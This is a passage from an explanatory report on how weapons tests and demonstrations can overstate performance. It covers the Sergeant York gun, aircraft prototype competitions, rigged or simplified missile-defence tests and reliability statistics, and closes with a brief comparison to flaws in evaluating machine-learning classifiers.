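The Army's experimentation centre, which evaluated the results first, doubted that 51 battles under such varied conditions could support a conclusion. It gave more weight to the individual chances that the guns had to engage an aircraft. The Sergeant York had more than 1,200 of these chances, and the centre judged it ineffective. Chances within one battle are not independent, because they share the same ground and tactics, so the larger sample was less of an improvement than its size suggests.

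The Army's test agency went back to analysing whole battles and dropped those in which the aircraft had posed no threat to the force. The Sergeant York gun passed on this smaller sample. The Army Secretary's office then took the official position that the gun was significantly better than the Vulcan. The Pentagon's new Office of Operational Test and Evaluation reviewed the same data and found that the gun was only a marginal improvement, did not adequately protect the force and broke down too often to be suitable for combat.

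The Army's verdict seems to have become more favourable as it moved up the chain of command. The Pentagon rejected that reading in its reply to GAO, saying that the first evaluation had been a quick look and that the later ones had better data. But the final verdicts also used different standards. The Army compared the Sergeant York with the Vulcan, while the Pentagon's office assessed whether the new gun did its job. If a force of 40 vehicles lost 30 when protected by the Vulcan and 21 when protected by the Sergeant York, the new gun would have cut losses by 30% and passed the Army's test, but the force would still have lost more than half its vehicles.

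Both sides agreed that the gun's worst weakness was that helicopters could hover beyond its reach and fire on the troops it was protecting. In its evaluation, the Army conceded that the gun was ineffective against these helicopters and pointed out that they were hovering at ranges greater than those it was designed for. Even a gun that fully met the specification would have had this problem, because helicopters could now attack from farther away than the specification required the gun to reach.

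Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York programme on August 27, 1985, after Ford had delivered 64 guns. According to the official evaluations, the gun had trouble with helicopters because of range. It also missed some specifications for its radar and for identifying certain incoming objects, but Time went further, reporting that week that the radar could not even locate hovering helicopters.

### What the warranty covered

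The Army had obtained an unusually broad warranty from Ford. Weapon makers normally guaranteed only their materials and workmanship, but Ford also had to correct faults in the design and in how the parts worked together, without raising the price or delaying delivery.

The warranty measured those faults against the contract's specifications in a developmental test. Ford was therefore responsible for the 22 specifications that the gun failed, but not for its inability to hit helicopters hovering out of range. GAO thought some of the benefit would carry over to the battlefield, which seems fair, since a more reliable power system would help anywhere. But Ford could have met all 163 specifications and fulfilled the warranty with a gun that still left troops exposed.

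Congress used much the same standard. According to Time, Congress released further money on condition that Weinberger certify that the gun met its contract's performance specifications. Checking the gun against those specifications would have revealed the unreliable power system but not the lack of range.

The price to the government stayed fairly stable until the cancellation. Such stability was rare for a large weapon, and GAO attributed it mostly to the contract's fixed prices. Those prices had also put pressure on the Army to keep buying the gun before it knew what the gun could do.

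### A similar strategy that worked

The Army bought the Multiple Launch Rocket System, which fires rockets from a vehicle, in nearly the same way. Two companies competed for 32 months, ending with a combined developmental and operational test. The winner then went into limited production, with options for more. The launcher entered service in March 1983, four months late and just over six years after the programme began. The Army was expecting the Sergeant York to take ten years when Weinberger cancelled it.

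GAO attributed the difference partly to what each weapon had to do. A rocket launcher works like artillery. It needs no radar, doesn't have to track moving targets and doesn't fight beside the tanks at the front. A test range can reproduce much more of that job than of a fight with a helicopter whose pilot is trying to survive.

The Army also scheduled an operational test of production launchers before it approved full production, whereas the original plan for the Sergeant York put that test after approval. The Army began full production before solving the launcher's remaining problems with reliability and accuracy. GAO suggested that the Army may have been confident because reliability was only 1% below the minimum and officials had a second operational test to reassure them, but it did not investigate the decision.

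This comparison is useful because the buyer and the method were so similar, but it involves only two weapons, and the easier one did better. A weapon can also enter service on time and then perform poorly. GAO said it could not separate the harm done by the Sergeant York's schedule from the difficulty of building the gun.

### The YF-16 and the YF-17

Aircraft competitions have a better reputation, and they deserve it for flying qualities. *The Use of Prototypes in Weapon System Development* (Smith, Barbour et al., 1981), a RAND Corporation study, covers four American competitions of the early 1970s. The best known was between General Dynamics' YF-16 and Northrop's YF-17.

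The Air Force began the project in 1972 to try out ideas for a small, agile fighter, with no formal plan to buy one. It paid each company slightly under $40 million and required only a best effort in return. Officials told bidders that even "a flatbed of bolts" would fulfil the contract if that was the best they could do for the money. Both companies still worked hard because they expected a production order to follow.

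The YF-16 began its test flights in February 1974 and the YF-17 in June. By December the YF-16 had made about 320 flights and the YF-17 about 230, but they never flew against each other. Company pilots, Air Force test pilots and operational Air Force pilots shared the flying about equally, and an operational pilot flew the YF-16 as early as its twelfth flight. Only two pilots flew both designs. The Air Force chose the YF-16 in January 1975.

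The prototype's flights predicted the finished aircraft's handling and performance well. General Dynamics lengthened the fuselage by ten inches and added 20 square feet of wing for the production version, the F-16A, and its engineers could use the prototype's results to forecast the effects. One important surprise was a stall when the nose pointed very steeply upwards, at angles the prototype had never flown.

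The tests also settled doubts about the YF-16's unusual control system. The aircraft was designed to be slightly unstable at low speeds, which made it more agile, and a computer kept it under control through electrical signals with no mechanical backup. Engineers quickly corrected the many faults that turned up, often by adjusting the computer, and pilots liked the result.

The Air Force might have chosen differently without the flights. People involved told Smith and colleagues that the YF-17 would probably have won a contest on paper because the YF-16 looked too risky, a claim the researchers could not verify. Expectations about the engines were certainly misleading. The YF-16's engine had already flown for more than 2,000 hours in another programme, while the YF-17's had not run on a test stand in its final form when Northrop won its contract. Yet the YF-16's engine kept its aircraft on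 the ground for longer during the trials.

The prototypes revealed much less about the rest of the weapon. The YF-16 had no combat radar and no system for directing its weapons. Its structure was about 25% stronger than it needed to be, so that pilots could fly hard manoeuvres without waiting for a full set of strength tests. Its designers expected it to last only a few hundred flying hours. General Dynamics redesigned the structure in detail for production and reported that the two versions had no interchangeable parts.

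Both companies borrowed parts from existing or obsolete aircraft to save time and money, which was sensible for a prototype. Most of the YF-16's subsystems then changed substantially, so its breakdown record was also little help in predicting how reliable the F-16A would be.

The Air Force had asked for a daytime dogfighter, but by the time it chose a winner, it wanted an aircraft that could also attack ground targets and operate in some bad weather. About six months before the flight tests ended, it decided to develop one of the designs fully.

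Test flights of prototypes did not make costs predictable. By September 1980, the expected cost of the F-16 programme, adjusted for inflation and the number of aircraft, was 19% above the estimate made when full development began. Smith and colleagues found that programmes with prototypes had somewhat less cost growth than others, but their sample included only four such programmes, and the older programmes in the comparison had had more time to overrun.

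The Navy adopted the losing aircraft, the YF-17, as the basis for its F-18, later the F/A-18, so both competitors eventually led to aircraft in service. Because the Navy developed its aircraft for different purposes, comparing the two in service is a poor way to check whether the fly-off ranked the prototypes correctly. Smith and colleagues did not have access to the prototypes' comparative results. They relied on the Air Force participants, who unanimously believed that the right aircraft had won but were not the most impartial judges, having taken part in the decision.

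In all four competitions, the analysts thought the service would have found the losing design acceptable too. As in other close contests, choosing the wrong design would probably have done the buyer little harm.

### What changed between prototype and production

For the A-10 attack aircraft, Smith and colleagues were able to set the winning prototype's measured performance beside that of the production aircraft.

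| Measure | YA-10 prototype | A-10A in production | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising speed at 5,000 feet | 281 knots | 342 knots | +22% |
| Top speed at sea level, without bombs | 350 knots | 368 knots | +5% |
| Sustained turn at 150 knots | 2.2 g | 2.0 g | −9% |
| Take-off run at forward-airstrip weight | 1,240 feet | 1,900 feet | +53% |
| Landing run at forward-airstrip weight | 1,050 feet | 1,460 feet | +39% |

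The production aircraft was faster than the prototype, turned about as well and needed far more runway. The prototype had understated some abilities and overstated others, which a single figure for overstatement would hide. The production engine gave less thrust than the Air Force had expected, the aircraft was heavier, and attempts to reduce its drag fell short. The Air Force accepted some loss of performance to keep the cost down.

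The fly-off also did not test the A-10's main weapon, a 30-millimetre gun. It was not ready, so the prototypes carried a 20-millimetre gun instead. When engineers later fitted the 30-millimetre gun to a YA-10, hot gas from the muzzle entered the engines and could make them stall. Photographs from the competition had already shown about a third of the smaller gun's gas flowing over the wing into an engine. A chemical additive in the ammunition solved the problem, but it left a residue that made it harder for the pilot to see out. However, the 30-millimetre gun was far more accurate than the Air Force had expected.

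The competition was an even weaker guide to whether the winner could run a production line. Fairchild delivered its two prototypes on time and within budget, but in mid-1974 the Air Force's office at Fairchild's plant criticised the company's inexperienced managers and poor machinery. Fairchild had not delivered a complete new fighter in nearly ten years, and its production workers were 54 years old on average. The Air Force had to supervise the programme much more closely, and increased its production staff from 34 to 114.

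A buyer can close some of these gaps by paying for a more complete prototype. In its competition for a new utility helicopter, the Army cared most about reliability and maintenance costs, which it couldn't judge from a bare airframe. Boeing Vertol and Sikorsky therefore built nearly finished machines and flew them for almost 3,000 hours. The prototype phase accounted for about 15% of the programme's total cost, compared with about 1% for the YF-16 and YF-17.

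Sikorsky's winning design, the UH-60 Black Hawk, met nearly all its flight goals. It missed the goal for vibration, but the Army learned this from the prototypes early enough to relax the requirement before production. The available evidence suggested that the Black Hawk had also generally met its demanding maintenance goals, but Smith and colleagues could not compare those goals directly with results in realistic use.

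Complete prototypes are less useful as evidence if the buyer later changes the product. After its attack helicopter competition, the Army replaced the planned missile and added a new system for aiming and night vision, though much of the airframe testing remained relevant.

### The X-32 and the X-35

The Joint Strike Fighter competition, between Boeing's X-32 and Lockheed Martin's X-35, shows the same division on a larger scale. The companies flew demonstrators to prove their basic designs, including short take-offs and vertical landings. But GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition*, published in May 2000, warned that these aircraft were not meant to demonstrate many of the technologies that the programme's cost and performance depended on. Avionics, weapons delivery, manufacturing and ease of support would get only laboratory or ground tests before the award.

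Congress responded by making the Pentagon certify that the key technologies were mature enough, which delayed the programme by six months, according to GAO. A second GAO report with the same title, *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (October 2001), warned that leaving problems until after production started could raise costs a hundredfold. GAO wanted to postpone full development, but the Pentagon disagreed, citing another independent assessment, and approved it on October 26, 2001. Lockheed Martin's design became the F-35.

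Some of the later trouble came from areas that the fly-off had left out. GAO describes years of rising costs and delays in Block 4, a programme to modernise the aircraft's hardware and software. In 2024 new F-35s arrived 238 days late on average. According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), the share of time that the aircraft could perform at least one of its missions fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in 2025.

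The demonstrators had to prove that they could land vertically, and the Marine Corps version, the F-35B, now does so routinely, but it is often not fit to fly. Readiness is nearly twice as high for the Air Force's version, which doesn't land vertically, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*. The Navy's version doesn't land vertically either, yet its readiness is about as poor as the F-35B's, so the landing system can't be the whole explanation.

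It would be unfair to blame the fly-off for all of this, because the readiness figures come more than twenty years after it and no prototype could have predicted every decision in between. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that programme officials told the auditors the root of the problem was an early preference for buying more jets. Delayed upgrades and newly delivered aircraft that were not yet ready for missions made it worse. Boeing's X-32 never entered service, so nobody knows whether it would have been easier to keep flying.

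### Why the record contains so many failures

Auditors rarely choose their cases at random. Senator William Roth asked for a review of the Sergeant York in November 1984, when the gun was already in trouble. Auditors may never review a weapon that works adequately, even if its demonstration made it look slightly better than it was.

The DoD Inspector General's *Effectiveness of Prototyping Acquisition Strategies for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (1994) is a broader review, but its auditors also chose programmes by judgement rather than at random. They looked at whether the Pentagon was using prototypes to find out if a concept was feasible, if the design worked and if the system would be useful to the military. They concluded that poor planning and disregard for existing rules had made prototyping less effective in five of six programmes. One senior Pentagon official accepted the finding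 but rejected most of the recommendations, and another rejected the finding. Even if the auditors were right about all five programmes, a sample chosen this way cannot show how often prototype programmes in general go wrong.

Selective reporting can make failures look much more common than they are. Suppose 100 competitions produce ten bad weapons, and auditors write about all ten but only nine of the other 90. Someone who read all their reports would find ten failures in 19 cases, and might put the failure rate at 53% when it was really 10%. Estimating the true rate requires averages across whole groups of programmes, including the uneventful ones.

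Besides the Sergeant York, GAO names two major Army weapons from the same period that followed accelerated strategies, the rocket launcher and the Black Hawk. They entered service 6.2 and 8.4 years after their programmes began, while seven weapons with more conventional strategies took nearly 12 years on average.

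## Case studies: missile-defence tests with easier targets and selected data

A rigged test is a different problem from a weapon that performs poorly after an honest competition. Critics have accused American missile-defence programmes of rigging tests since the early 1990s, and GAO investigated two of those tests in detail. It found a plan to fake results, some defensible decisions to make tests easier, and reports whose wording could mislead.

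### The Homing Overlay Experiment

Until the 1980s, American missile interceptors carried nuclear warheads because they could not get close enough to destroy a target any other way. In the Homing Overlay Experiment, the Army tried to destroy targets by colliding with them. In each of four flights in 1983 and 1984, it launched a target from California and an interceptor from Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. The interceptor had to find the target with a heat-detecting infrared sensor and steer into its path above the atmosphere. The first three interceptors missed. The fourth hit on June 10, 1984, at a combined speed of more than four miles a second, according to *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an Army history in The Eagle.

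In August 1993, the New York Times quoted four unnamed former officials who said the programme had rigged the fourth test. According to the summary in the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, the deception was meant to make the Soviet Union waste money on countermeasures, but the false information also reached Congress, which was funding the programme. "The hit looked beautiful, so Congress didn't ask questions," one scientist said. The most specific charge was that the target carried a beacon and the interceptor a receiver tuned to it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test* quoted this charge but doubted it. The Independent's *Test inquiry* (1993) reported that Caspar Weinberger, defence secretary at the time of the test, denied the allegation and that Les Aspin, defence secretary in 1993, ordered an inquiry.

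Senator David Pryor asked GAO to investigate. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed that the Pentagon had a deception plan. The target carried explosives that would blow it up even if the interceptor missed, so that Soviet observers would mistake a near miss for a hit. The plan was in place for the first two flights, but both interceptors missed by too much for an explosion to look like a hit. The Pentagon dropped the plan before the third flight and never told Congress about it.

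GAO also found that the fourth hit was real. The flight data were consistent with a collision, and the collision, not an explosive charge, destroyed the target. The target's beacon helped ground crews track the flight safely, but the interceptor had no receiver for it.

However, the Pentagon had made the target easier to see in infrared for the fourth flight and did not tell Congress about that either. GAO thought the change reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would perform, and concluded that the Army had not misrepresented the result. Pryor remained convinced that the change was part of a pattern of deception, according to European Stars and Stripes' *Star Wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive Soviets* (1994).

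GAO's defence of the engineering is persuasive. After three misses, the Army needed to know whether an interceptor could steer itself into a target at all, and a test with a brighter target could still show that. Pryor's criticism of how the test was reported is stronger. In GAO's report, Spencer, Walter and colleagues describe the experiment's purpose as hitting a target representative of Soviet warheads. A member of Congress who knew that purpose and heard only about the hit would have assumed that the target was as hard to see as a Soviet warhead, and so could not have allowed for the difference.

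The silence also mattered because, after three failures, the programme's funding depended heavily on the fourth test. GAO had earlier found that officials publicly exaggerated the results of four of seven key flight experiments in the wider missile-defence programme, though the officials disputed most of this (Aviation Week, 1992).

### Integrated Flight Test 1A

An attacker can protect a warhead by releasing decoys such as balloons, which travel alongside it because space has no air to slow them down. An interceptor therefore needs software that can pick out the warhead. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) examines an early test of such software, and a companion report of the same title and date also covers a lawsuit over the software.

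In 1990 the Pentagon hired three companies to develop rival kill vehicles, the part of an interceptor that collides with the warhead. By 1997 two were left. One was Boeing, whose subcontractor TRW wrote the software, and the other became part of Raytheon. In June 1997 a rocket carried Boeing's sensor past a mock warhead and eight decoys, with no attempt to hit any of them. The sensor recorded the objects' infrared signals for about 54 seconds and sent them to the ground, where the companies analysed them afterwards.

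Boeing processed the signals first. One of its engineers tracked the objects by hand, because the automatic tracking software was not ready. TRW's software then measured certain features of each object's signal and compared them with reference data, which were predictions of how each object would look at each moment of the flight. It ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead. In August the companies reported that the mock warhead had ranked first.

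The sensor did not get as cold as it should have, its power supply produced electrical noise, and its rate of false detections was more than 200 times Boeing's own limit. Boeing had known about the cooling and power problems before the flight, and had decided not to judge the sensor by most of its original requirements.

Boeing and TRW described these faults in the body of their August 22 report, but the summary called the sensor's performance "excellent". When GAO asked why, Boeing replied that it knew of no other sensor that could have produced any useful data in those conditions. An engineer could reasonably admire that, but a reader who wanted to know whether the sensor had met its targets would have taken "excellent" to mean that it had.

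### How TRW scored the software

In April 1998 the companies disclosed in writing that TRW had based its result on only about a third of the signals the sensor had collected. TRW had also cut the reference data to match the part of the flight it used.

Most of the missing signals came from early in the flight, when the sensor's temperature was fluctuating and signals kept dropping out. TRW had designed its software to drop an object when its signal stopped for too long, so these gaps would have made it start again. After leaving out that part of the flight, TRW also had to leave out the matching reference data, because the software compares each signal with a prediction for the same moment. The cut was logical, but it made the claim much narrower. The software had identified the warhead in the part of the flight where the sensor worked steadily, whereas a real interceptor would have to work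 throughout the flight.

TRW's treatment of the last few seconds is harder to defend. The April report included several seconds that the August report had left out, and one decoy began to rise in the ranking during that time. The warhead stayed first, but the April report still did not cover the whole flight, so GAO could not tell whether a decoy would have ranked first in the remaining seconds.

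The explanations for this cut also differed. Government reviewers said TRW stopped using the signals when objects began leaving the sensor's view, but GAO found that the cut came several seconds earlier. Boeing said the last signals were blurred because the sensor was flying past the objects, which would not happen on a collision course. That is plausible, but GAO could not confirm that TRW had used all the unblurred signals. TRW also said a later version of its software had processed a fuller set of signals and still chosen the warhead, but GAO found no such analysis in the August 22 report.

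By December 1997, TRW had changed the model that produced its reference data, and the warhead ranked higher with the new data. The change was sensible before the next flight, when a decoy might otherwise have become the target. But a better ranking on the old signals was weak evidence of how the software would do on new ones, because TRW had already seen which object was causing the trouble. Ghosroy (2005), the lead technical analyst on GAO's review, warned in a letter to Congress that a company that can change the reference data after a test can get a match with almost any signals.

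### Who checked the result

Two groups reviewed the software for the government, and neither tested the claim from the raw data. Nichols Research, a company that advised the project office, ran the software through 48 simulated attacks, and the software succeeded in 45. But the simulated decoys were simpler than those in the flight, and Nichols gave the software perfect knowledge of how every object would look. Nichols had also planned to use the real signals but dropped this step for lack of resources. Its engineers said the step would take about two weeks once they had all the information they needed.

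The other group, five scientists from government-funded research centres, did use signals from the flight, but only the one-third that TRW had selected, after both companies had processed them. The scientists built their reference data from 200 of TRW's own 1,000 simulations and got essentially the same answer as TRW. Their work usefully checked for mistakes in the last stages of the calculation, but it could not show whether TRW had chosen its signals fairly. They also called the software fragile, because it was unlikely to work well if real objects looked different from the predictions.

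The competition between Boeing and Raytheon made it harder for officials to check the contractors' work. They were wary of favouring either company, so they mostly watched Boeing's work without directing it. They relied on Boeing to supervise TRW, and Boeing told GAO that it only had to make sure TRW's analyses seemed reasonable. A buyer that limits its oversight to keep a competition fair may therefore learn less about each product before the award.

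### The lawsuit and the fraud question

Nira Schwartz, an engineer at TRW, complained in February 1996 that a planned addition to the software could not do its job. TRW fired her the next month. In April she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and share any money the government recovers. TRW removed the disputed addition later that year, before the flight. Schwartz later widened her suit to include the basic software and the reports on the 1997 test. She alleged that TRW had left out the final seconds because the software was choosing a decoy.

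The Justice Department investigated until March 1999 and then declined to join Schwartz's suit. According to GAO, its lawyers relied mainly on the two technical reviews, neither of which could settle whether the software had picked out the warhead. They also considered a letter in which the Army command responsible for the contract argued that the companies' bills were not false claims, because the contract required only their "best efforts". The department's decision therefore did not show that the test reports were accurate. Schwartz continued the suit, although fewer than one in ten such suits succeed without the department's help.

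Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysed the test himself and wrote to the White House in May 2000. He alleged that the companies and the programme office had tampered with data to hide that very simple decoys could defeat the system. He also argued that the sensor could detect no usable difference between the warhead and the decoys. A former chief scientist for missile defence at Lockheed told GAO that such differences probably existed, but that engineers might not be able to predict them well enough to use them.

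GAO concluded that the companies had disclosed the test's main results and limitations to the project office, but did not decide whether they had committed fraud. Ghosroy objected that GAO had replaced Congress's question, whether anyone had falsified results, with an easier one about disclosure. Walker (2003), the head of GAO, had already defended the change, saying that the fraud question was before a court. Walker also considered words such as "excellent" subjective and not obviously false.

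Accounts also differed on when the companies disclosed the problems. Officials said the companies had described every problem orally in late August 1997, but nobody could produce a record of the meeting, and Ghosroy doubted that it had happened. Even by GAO's account, the companies admitted in writing that signals were missing more than seven months after they had claimed success in writing. The project office did not specifically pass the problems on to others in the Pentagon, so officials further from the work were less likely to know how limited the result was.

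Programme officials told GAO that the test was an early experiment, meant neither to show that the sensor met its requirements nor to decide an award. The later award gives this some support, because Boeing took charge of the whole missile-defence system in April 1998 and then chose Raytheon's kill vehicle over its own, despite the "excellent" report on its sensor. But companies had a reason to look good while they were competing, whatever the official purpose of the test.

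### From eight decoys to one

The programme had planned to use the same nine objects in its first attempts to hit a warhead. It used two.

| Object | Sensor tests, 1997–98 | First three interception tests, 1999–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mock warhead | 1 | 1 |
| Large balloon | 1 | 1 |
| Medium balloons | 2 | 0 |
| Small balloons | 2 | 0 |
| Light replicas of the warhead | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 2 |

Postol saw this as an attempt to hide the sensor's weakness. Officials told GAO they were following the advice of an independent panel led by Larry Welch, which had pointed out that American interceptors could not yet reliably hit even a simple target. The panel wanted no decoys in the early tests, and the programme kept one as a compromise.

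Starting with simple tests makes sense because, if an interceptor misses a warhead surrounded by decoys, engineers may struggle to tell whether it targeted the wrong object or steered badly towards the right one. The next flights supported the panel's argument. In January 2000 the kill vehicle's sensor failed, and in July the kill vehicle never separated from its rocket, so engineers would have learned nothing from more decoys in either test.

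The companies' preferences are harder to interpret. Raytheon wanted to keep all nine objects and was confident of finding the warhead, which counts somewhat against Postol's explanation. Boeing and TRW recommended using only four, leaving out the medium balloons and the replicas. They said that medium balloons did not inflate reliably, and one had inflated only partly in the 1997 test. But the decoy that had risen in TRW's ranking was also a medium balloon, so leaving these balloons out also removed the source of an awkward result.

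The decoy that remained was easy to recognise. Wright (2019) calculates in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018*, a critical review for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that in the first interception test the large balloon appeared to the sensor about six times as bright as the warhead. The kill vehicle also received a description of each object in advance. When the balloon failed to inflate properly in July 2000, the programme's director, Ronald Kadish, said on camera that it presented "a problem for the system that we didn't expect."

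Wright finds that no test up to 2018 included realistic decoys. Some had no decoys, and others used objects that looked very different from the warhead. Officials had argued early on that the likely attackers could build only simple missiles, but Wright expects that North Korea could disguise a warhead or make it tumble. In either case, a hit under these conditions is good evidence that the interceptor can reach a warhead it has already identified, but weak evidence that it can identify one among unfamiliar decoys. Simplified targets were justified for early experiments, but the tests kept using them even after the government decided to deploy the system, following the eighth interception test.

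A simplified test misleads when someone uses its result as evidence about the harder task. The Welch panel's approach was sound as long as officials claimed only that they were learning to hit a target. TRW's claim that its software had identified the warhead needed the qualification "in about a third of the signals", which the companies did not put in writing until the following April.

### The same mistakes with machine-learning classifiers

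TRW's program was a classifier, which sorts objects into categories. Tests of machine-learning classifiers, which learn the categories from examples, can contain the same errors.

Suppose a supplier tests a program that identifies skin diseases on 900 photographs. It gets 270 of the 300 sharp photographs right and 270 of the 600 blurred ones, so its accuracy is 90% on sharp photographs but 60% overall. A clinic where two in three photographs are also blurred should expect 60%. The supplier could fairly report 90% if the program automatically rejected blurred photographs in the clinic and the supplier told the buyer that it would reject two in three.

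The supplier also has to decide what counts as blurred before it sees the results. If it looks through the 30 mistakes on sharp photographs and decides that 15 of them were a little blurred after all, the score rises to 270 out of 285, or 95%. Each exclusion may look reasonable, but the supplier has not checked whether any of the photographs in its 270 successes were also a little blurred.

Analysing the same data repeatedly can produce a success by chance. A program that picks one of nine objects at random will find the warhead 11% of the time. If an analyst tries several unrelated ways of selecting the data and reports the best result, the chance of at least one success rises to 45% for five attempts and 69% for ten. Repeated takes of a staged AI video raise the chance of success in the same way. Different analyses of one flight overlap, so the real chance would rise more slowly, and GAO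 did not establish that TRW had searched for a flattering selection. But the sensor's many measurements all came from one warhead and one set of decoys, so even a result obtained without selecting favourable data would have been a single success.

Prior knowledge of the test can inflate a score even more. A program that stores labelled photographs and gives each new one the label of its closest match will score 100% when tested on the photographs it has stored, even if the labels are random. Changing a classifier after seeing its test results and then scoring it on the same test is a milder form of this mistake. A test set that the supplier has never been able to see prevents it.

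Giving a classifier accurate descriptions of its targets before a test is fair if it will also have them when deployed. A factory can give its bolt-sorting machine the exact shape of every bolt it makes. A missile-defence system, however, may have to recognise decoys that an enemy has designed to differ from anything in the system's reference data. Testing such a system on familiar examples mainly measures how well it recognises what its makers have already described to it.

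## Statistics: test results compared across many weapon programmes

Studies of many weapon programmes give some idea of how often a good test result is followed by a poor weapon, which case studies of weapons already in trouble can't show. Some of the multi-programme studies compare an early test of each weapon with a later, more realistic one, and others compare programmes that built prototypes with programmes that didn't.

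### The same weapons in two tests

A chart in the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) comes closest to measuring how much early tests overstate later performance. The Council advises the US government on science, and the Pentagon had asked it how to make weapons more reliable. The chart covers 44 major Army systems from 1995 to 2004, each of which went through a developmental test and then a more realistic operational test.

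For each system, the chart shows the logarithm of the ratio of its reliability in the developmental test to its reliability in the operational test, where reliability is some version of the average time between failures. If a truck averages 100 hours between failures in the developmental test and 50 in the operational test, the ratio is two and the logarithm is positive. The logarithm is zero if the two results are equal and negative if the truck does better in the operational test.

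The colour of each bar shows whether the system met its reliability requirement. Green means it met the requirement in both tests, black in neither, red only in the developmental test, and brown only in the operational test. The chapter's text gives no totals for the four groups and no average ratio. It describes the operational estimates only as tending to be "considerably lower".

Totals of the red and black bars would be a limited guide to how closely the two tests agree. If the Army requires 100 hours between failures, a truck that manages 105 hours in the first test and 95 in the second gets a red bar, although the results are nearly the same. One that manages 90 hours and then 30 gets a black bar, even though the first test overstated its reliability threefold.

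The 44 systems came from an Army database. Each had results from both tests, on the same measure and taken fairly close together. The short interval makes the comparison fairer because it left less time for design changes, but it also excluded weapons that spent a long time in repair between the tests. The sample also leaves out any weapons that the Army abandoned after the first test, since they had no second result. The chart comes from unpublished work by Ernest Seglie, so other researchers can't easily check it.

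Luck may account for part of the gap. Officials normally send a weapon on to the operational test when its developmental result is close to the requirement. Some weapons get that close because their developmental test went unusually well, and they will tend to do worse in the operational test even if it is no harder. This resembles the winner's curse, except that weapons are selected by a pass mark rather than by competition between bidders. The effect is weaker if officials also let through weapons that missed the requirement.

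### Why weapons fail more often in the field

The panel suggests four likely causes for the gap:

- Highly trained people operate the weapon in developmental tests, whereas ordinary soldiers operate it later.
- Developmental tests often leave out enemy systems and countermeasures.
- The events follow a script, and the operators often know what comes next.
- Computer models stand in for some of the weapon's functions.

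The use of computer models may explain why faults in the connections between parts often appear first in operational tests. The panel did not estimate how much each cause contributes.

Paul Ellner, an Army reliability analyst, gave the panel the example of a vehicle with a turret. In the developmental test, the contractor's technicians operated the vehicle while it stood still and drew its power from the base. In the operational test, soldiers drove it on its own power.

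| Estimate | Turret's share of the vehicle's failure rate |
|---|---|
| Developmental test as run | 8% |
| Developmental test, reweighted to match expected missions | 23.9% |
| Operational test | 60.4% |

When a test spent too much time on easy conditions, reweighting its results gives a much better forecast without further testing. Ellner described a case in which 10% of test runs but 80% of real missions are on rough ground. If the vehicle fails once per 100 hours on smooth ground and five times per 100 hours on rough ground, the test would show 1.4 failures per 100 hours, while the reweighted figure would be 4.2.

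For the turret, reweighting accounted for less than a third of the rise from 8% to 60.4%. The rest presumably came from conditions that the first test left out, such as the shaking of a moving vehicle. Reweighting cannot correct for these omissions, because it only gives more weight to conditions that the test covered too briefly.

The table gives shares of failures, which don't show how often the vehicle broke down. But if everything except the turret failed equally often in both tests, the turret must have failed about 17 times as often in the operational test, and the whole vehicle 2.3 times as often. The other parts probably failed more often too once the vehicle was moving, in which case both estimates are too low.

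Another remedy is to demand a better result in the developmental test. If similar weapons have usually run two-thirds as long between failures in operational tests as in developmental ones, a weapon required to run 100 hours between failures should run 150 in the developmental test. Ellner recommended setting the developmental goal above the requirement, but warned that this can't make up for a large gap between the two kinds of test. Even a weapon that never fails in the developmental test may have faults that appear only in realistic use.

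Operational tests also miss some faults because they are short and use only a few copies of the weapon. They seldom reveal metal fatigue or the effects of age, so the panel expected some faults to appear only after deployment. But makers can fix the faults that a test does reveal, so a weapon may be more or less reliable in service than it was in the test.

### How often weapons miss their requirements

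The National Research Council also cites 52 evaluations that the Pentagon's operational testing office sent to Congress from 2006 to 2011. Half of the systems missed their reliability thresholds and the office judged 30% unsuitable for use, but the Pentagon cancelled none of the 52. At least ten systems must have missed their threshold without being judged unsuitable.

Other counts that the panel cites give very different failure rates:

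| Period | Unit counted | Share that missed the reliability requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–1990 | Operational tests of major systems | 59% |
| 1996–2000 | Operational tests of major systems | 80% |
| 1997–2006 | Operational tests of major Army systems | About two-thirds |
| From 1985 to the panel's workshop | 170 systems under the testing office | 30% |
| 2006–2011 | 52 evaluations sent to Congress | 50% |

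A rate of 30% over the whole period is hard to reconcile with rates of 59% and then 80% during parts of it, and the panel does not explain the discrepancy. Some of the difference may arise because some counts cover systems and others cover tests, and a weapon can fail one test and pass the next. A single failure rate for American weapons is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which count it comes from.

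Suitability is a broader standard that also covers matters such as maintenance, safety and training. The testing office, DOT&E (2010), reported in a memo that only about 75% of systems had proved suitable in operational tests over the office's 25 years, and that the situation was not improving.

High failure rates in operational tests may reflect bad weapons rather than misleading earlier tests. The earlier tests may even have shown that the weapons were bad. The Defense Science Board's *Developmental Test & Evaluation* (2008) supports this explanation. The Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, found that from the 1970s the armed services had increasingly tested weapons from the start of development and fixed faults as they appeared. They mostly stopped doing so in the mid-to-late 1990s, when the Pentagon was also losing many of its experienced engineers and testers. The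 Board thought weapons were missing their requirements mainly because the original designs were unreliable.

A badly designed weapon should do poorly in both tests, so the Board's explanation accounts for the failure rates better than for the gap between the two tests. But the Board also described changes that could have widened the gap. The Army made government-run developmental testing optional, and the Air Force increasingly left such tests to the contractor. The government sometimes had only limited access to the contractor's data. These changes overlapped with the years that the chart of 44 systems covers.

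Even so, the gap probably reflects unrealistic testing more than sales pressure. Most developmental tests take place after the government has awarded the development contract, when the supplier is no longer competing for it. The supplier still wants to pass, because production orders depend on it, but the panel's four causes would lower a weapon's results in the field even if the supplier had nothing to gain from the test. Demonstrations before the award often have the same four weaknesses, and the supplier is also still competing for the contract. They may therefore overstate reliability by at least as much, although these figures can't confirm it.

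### Programmes with and without prototypes

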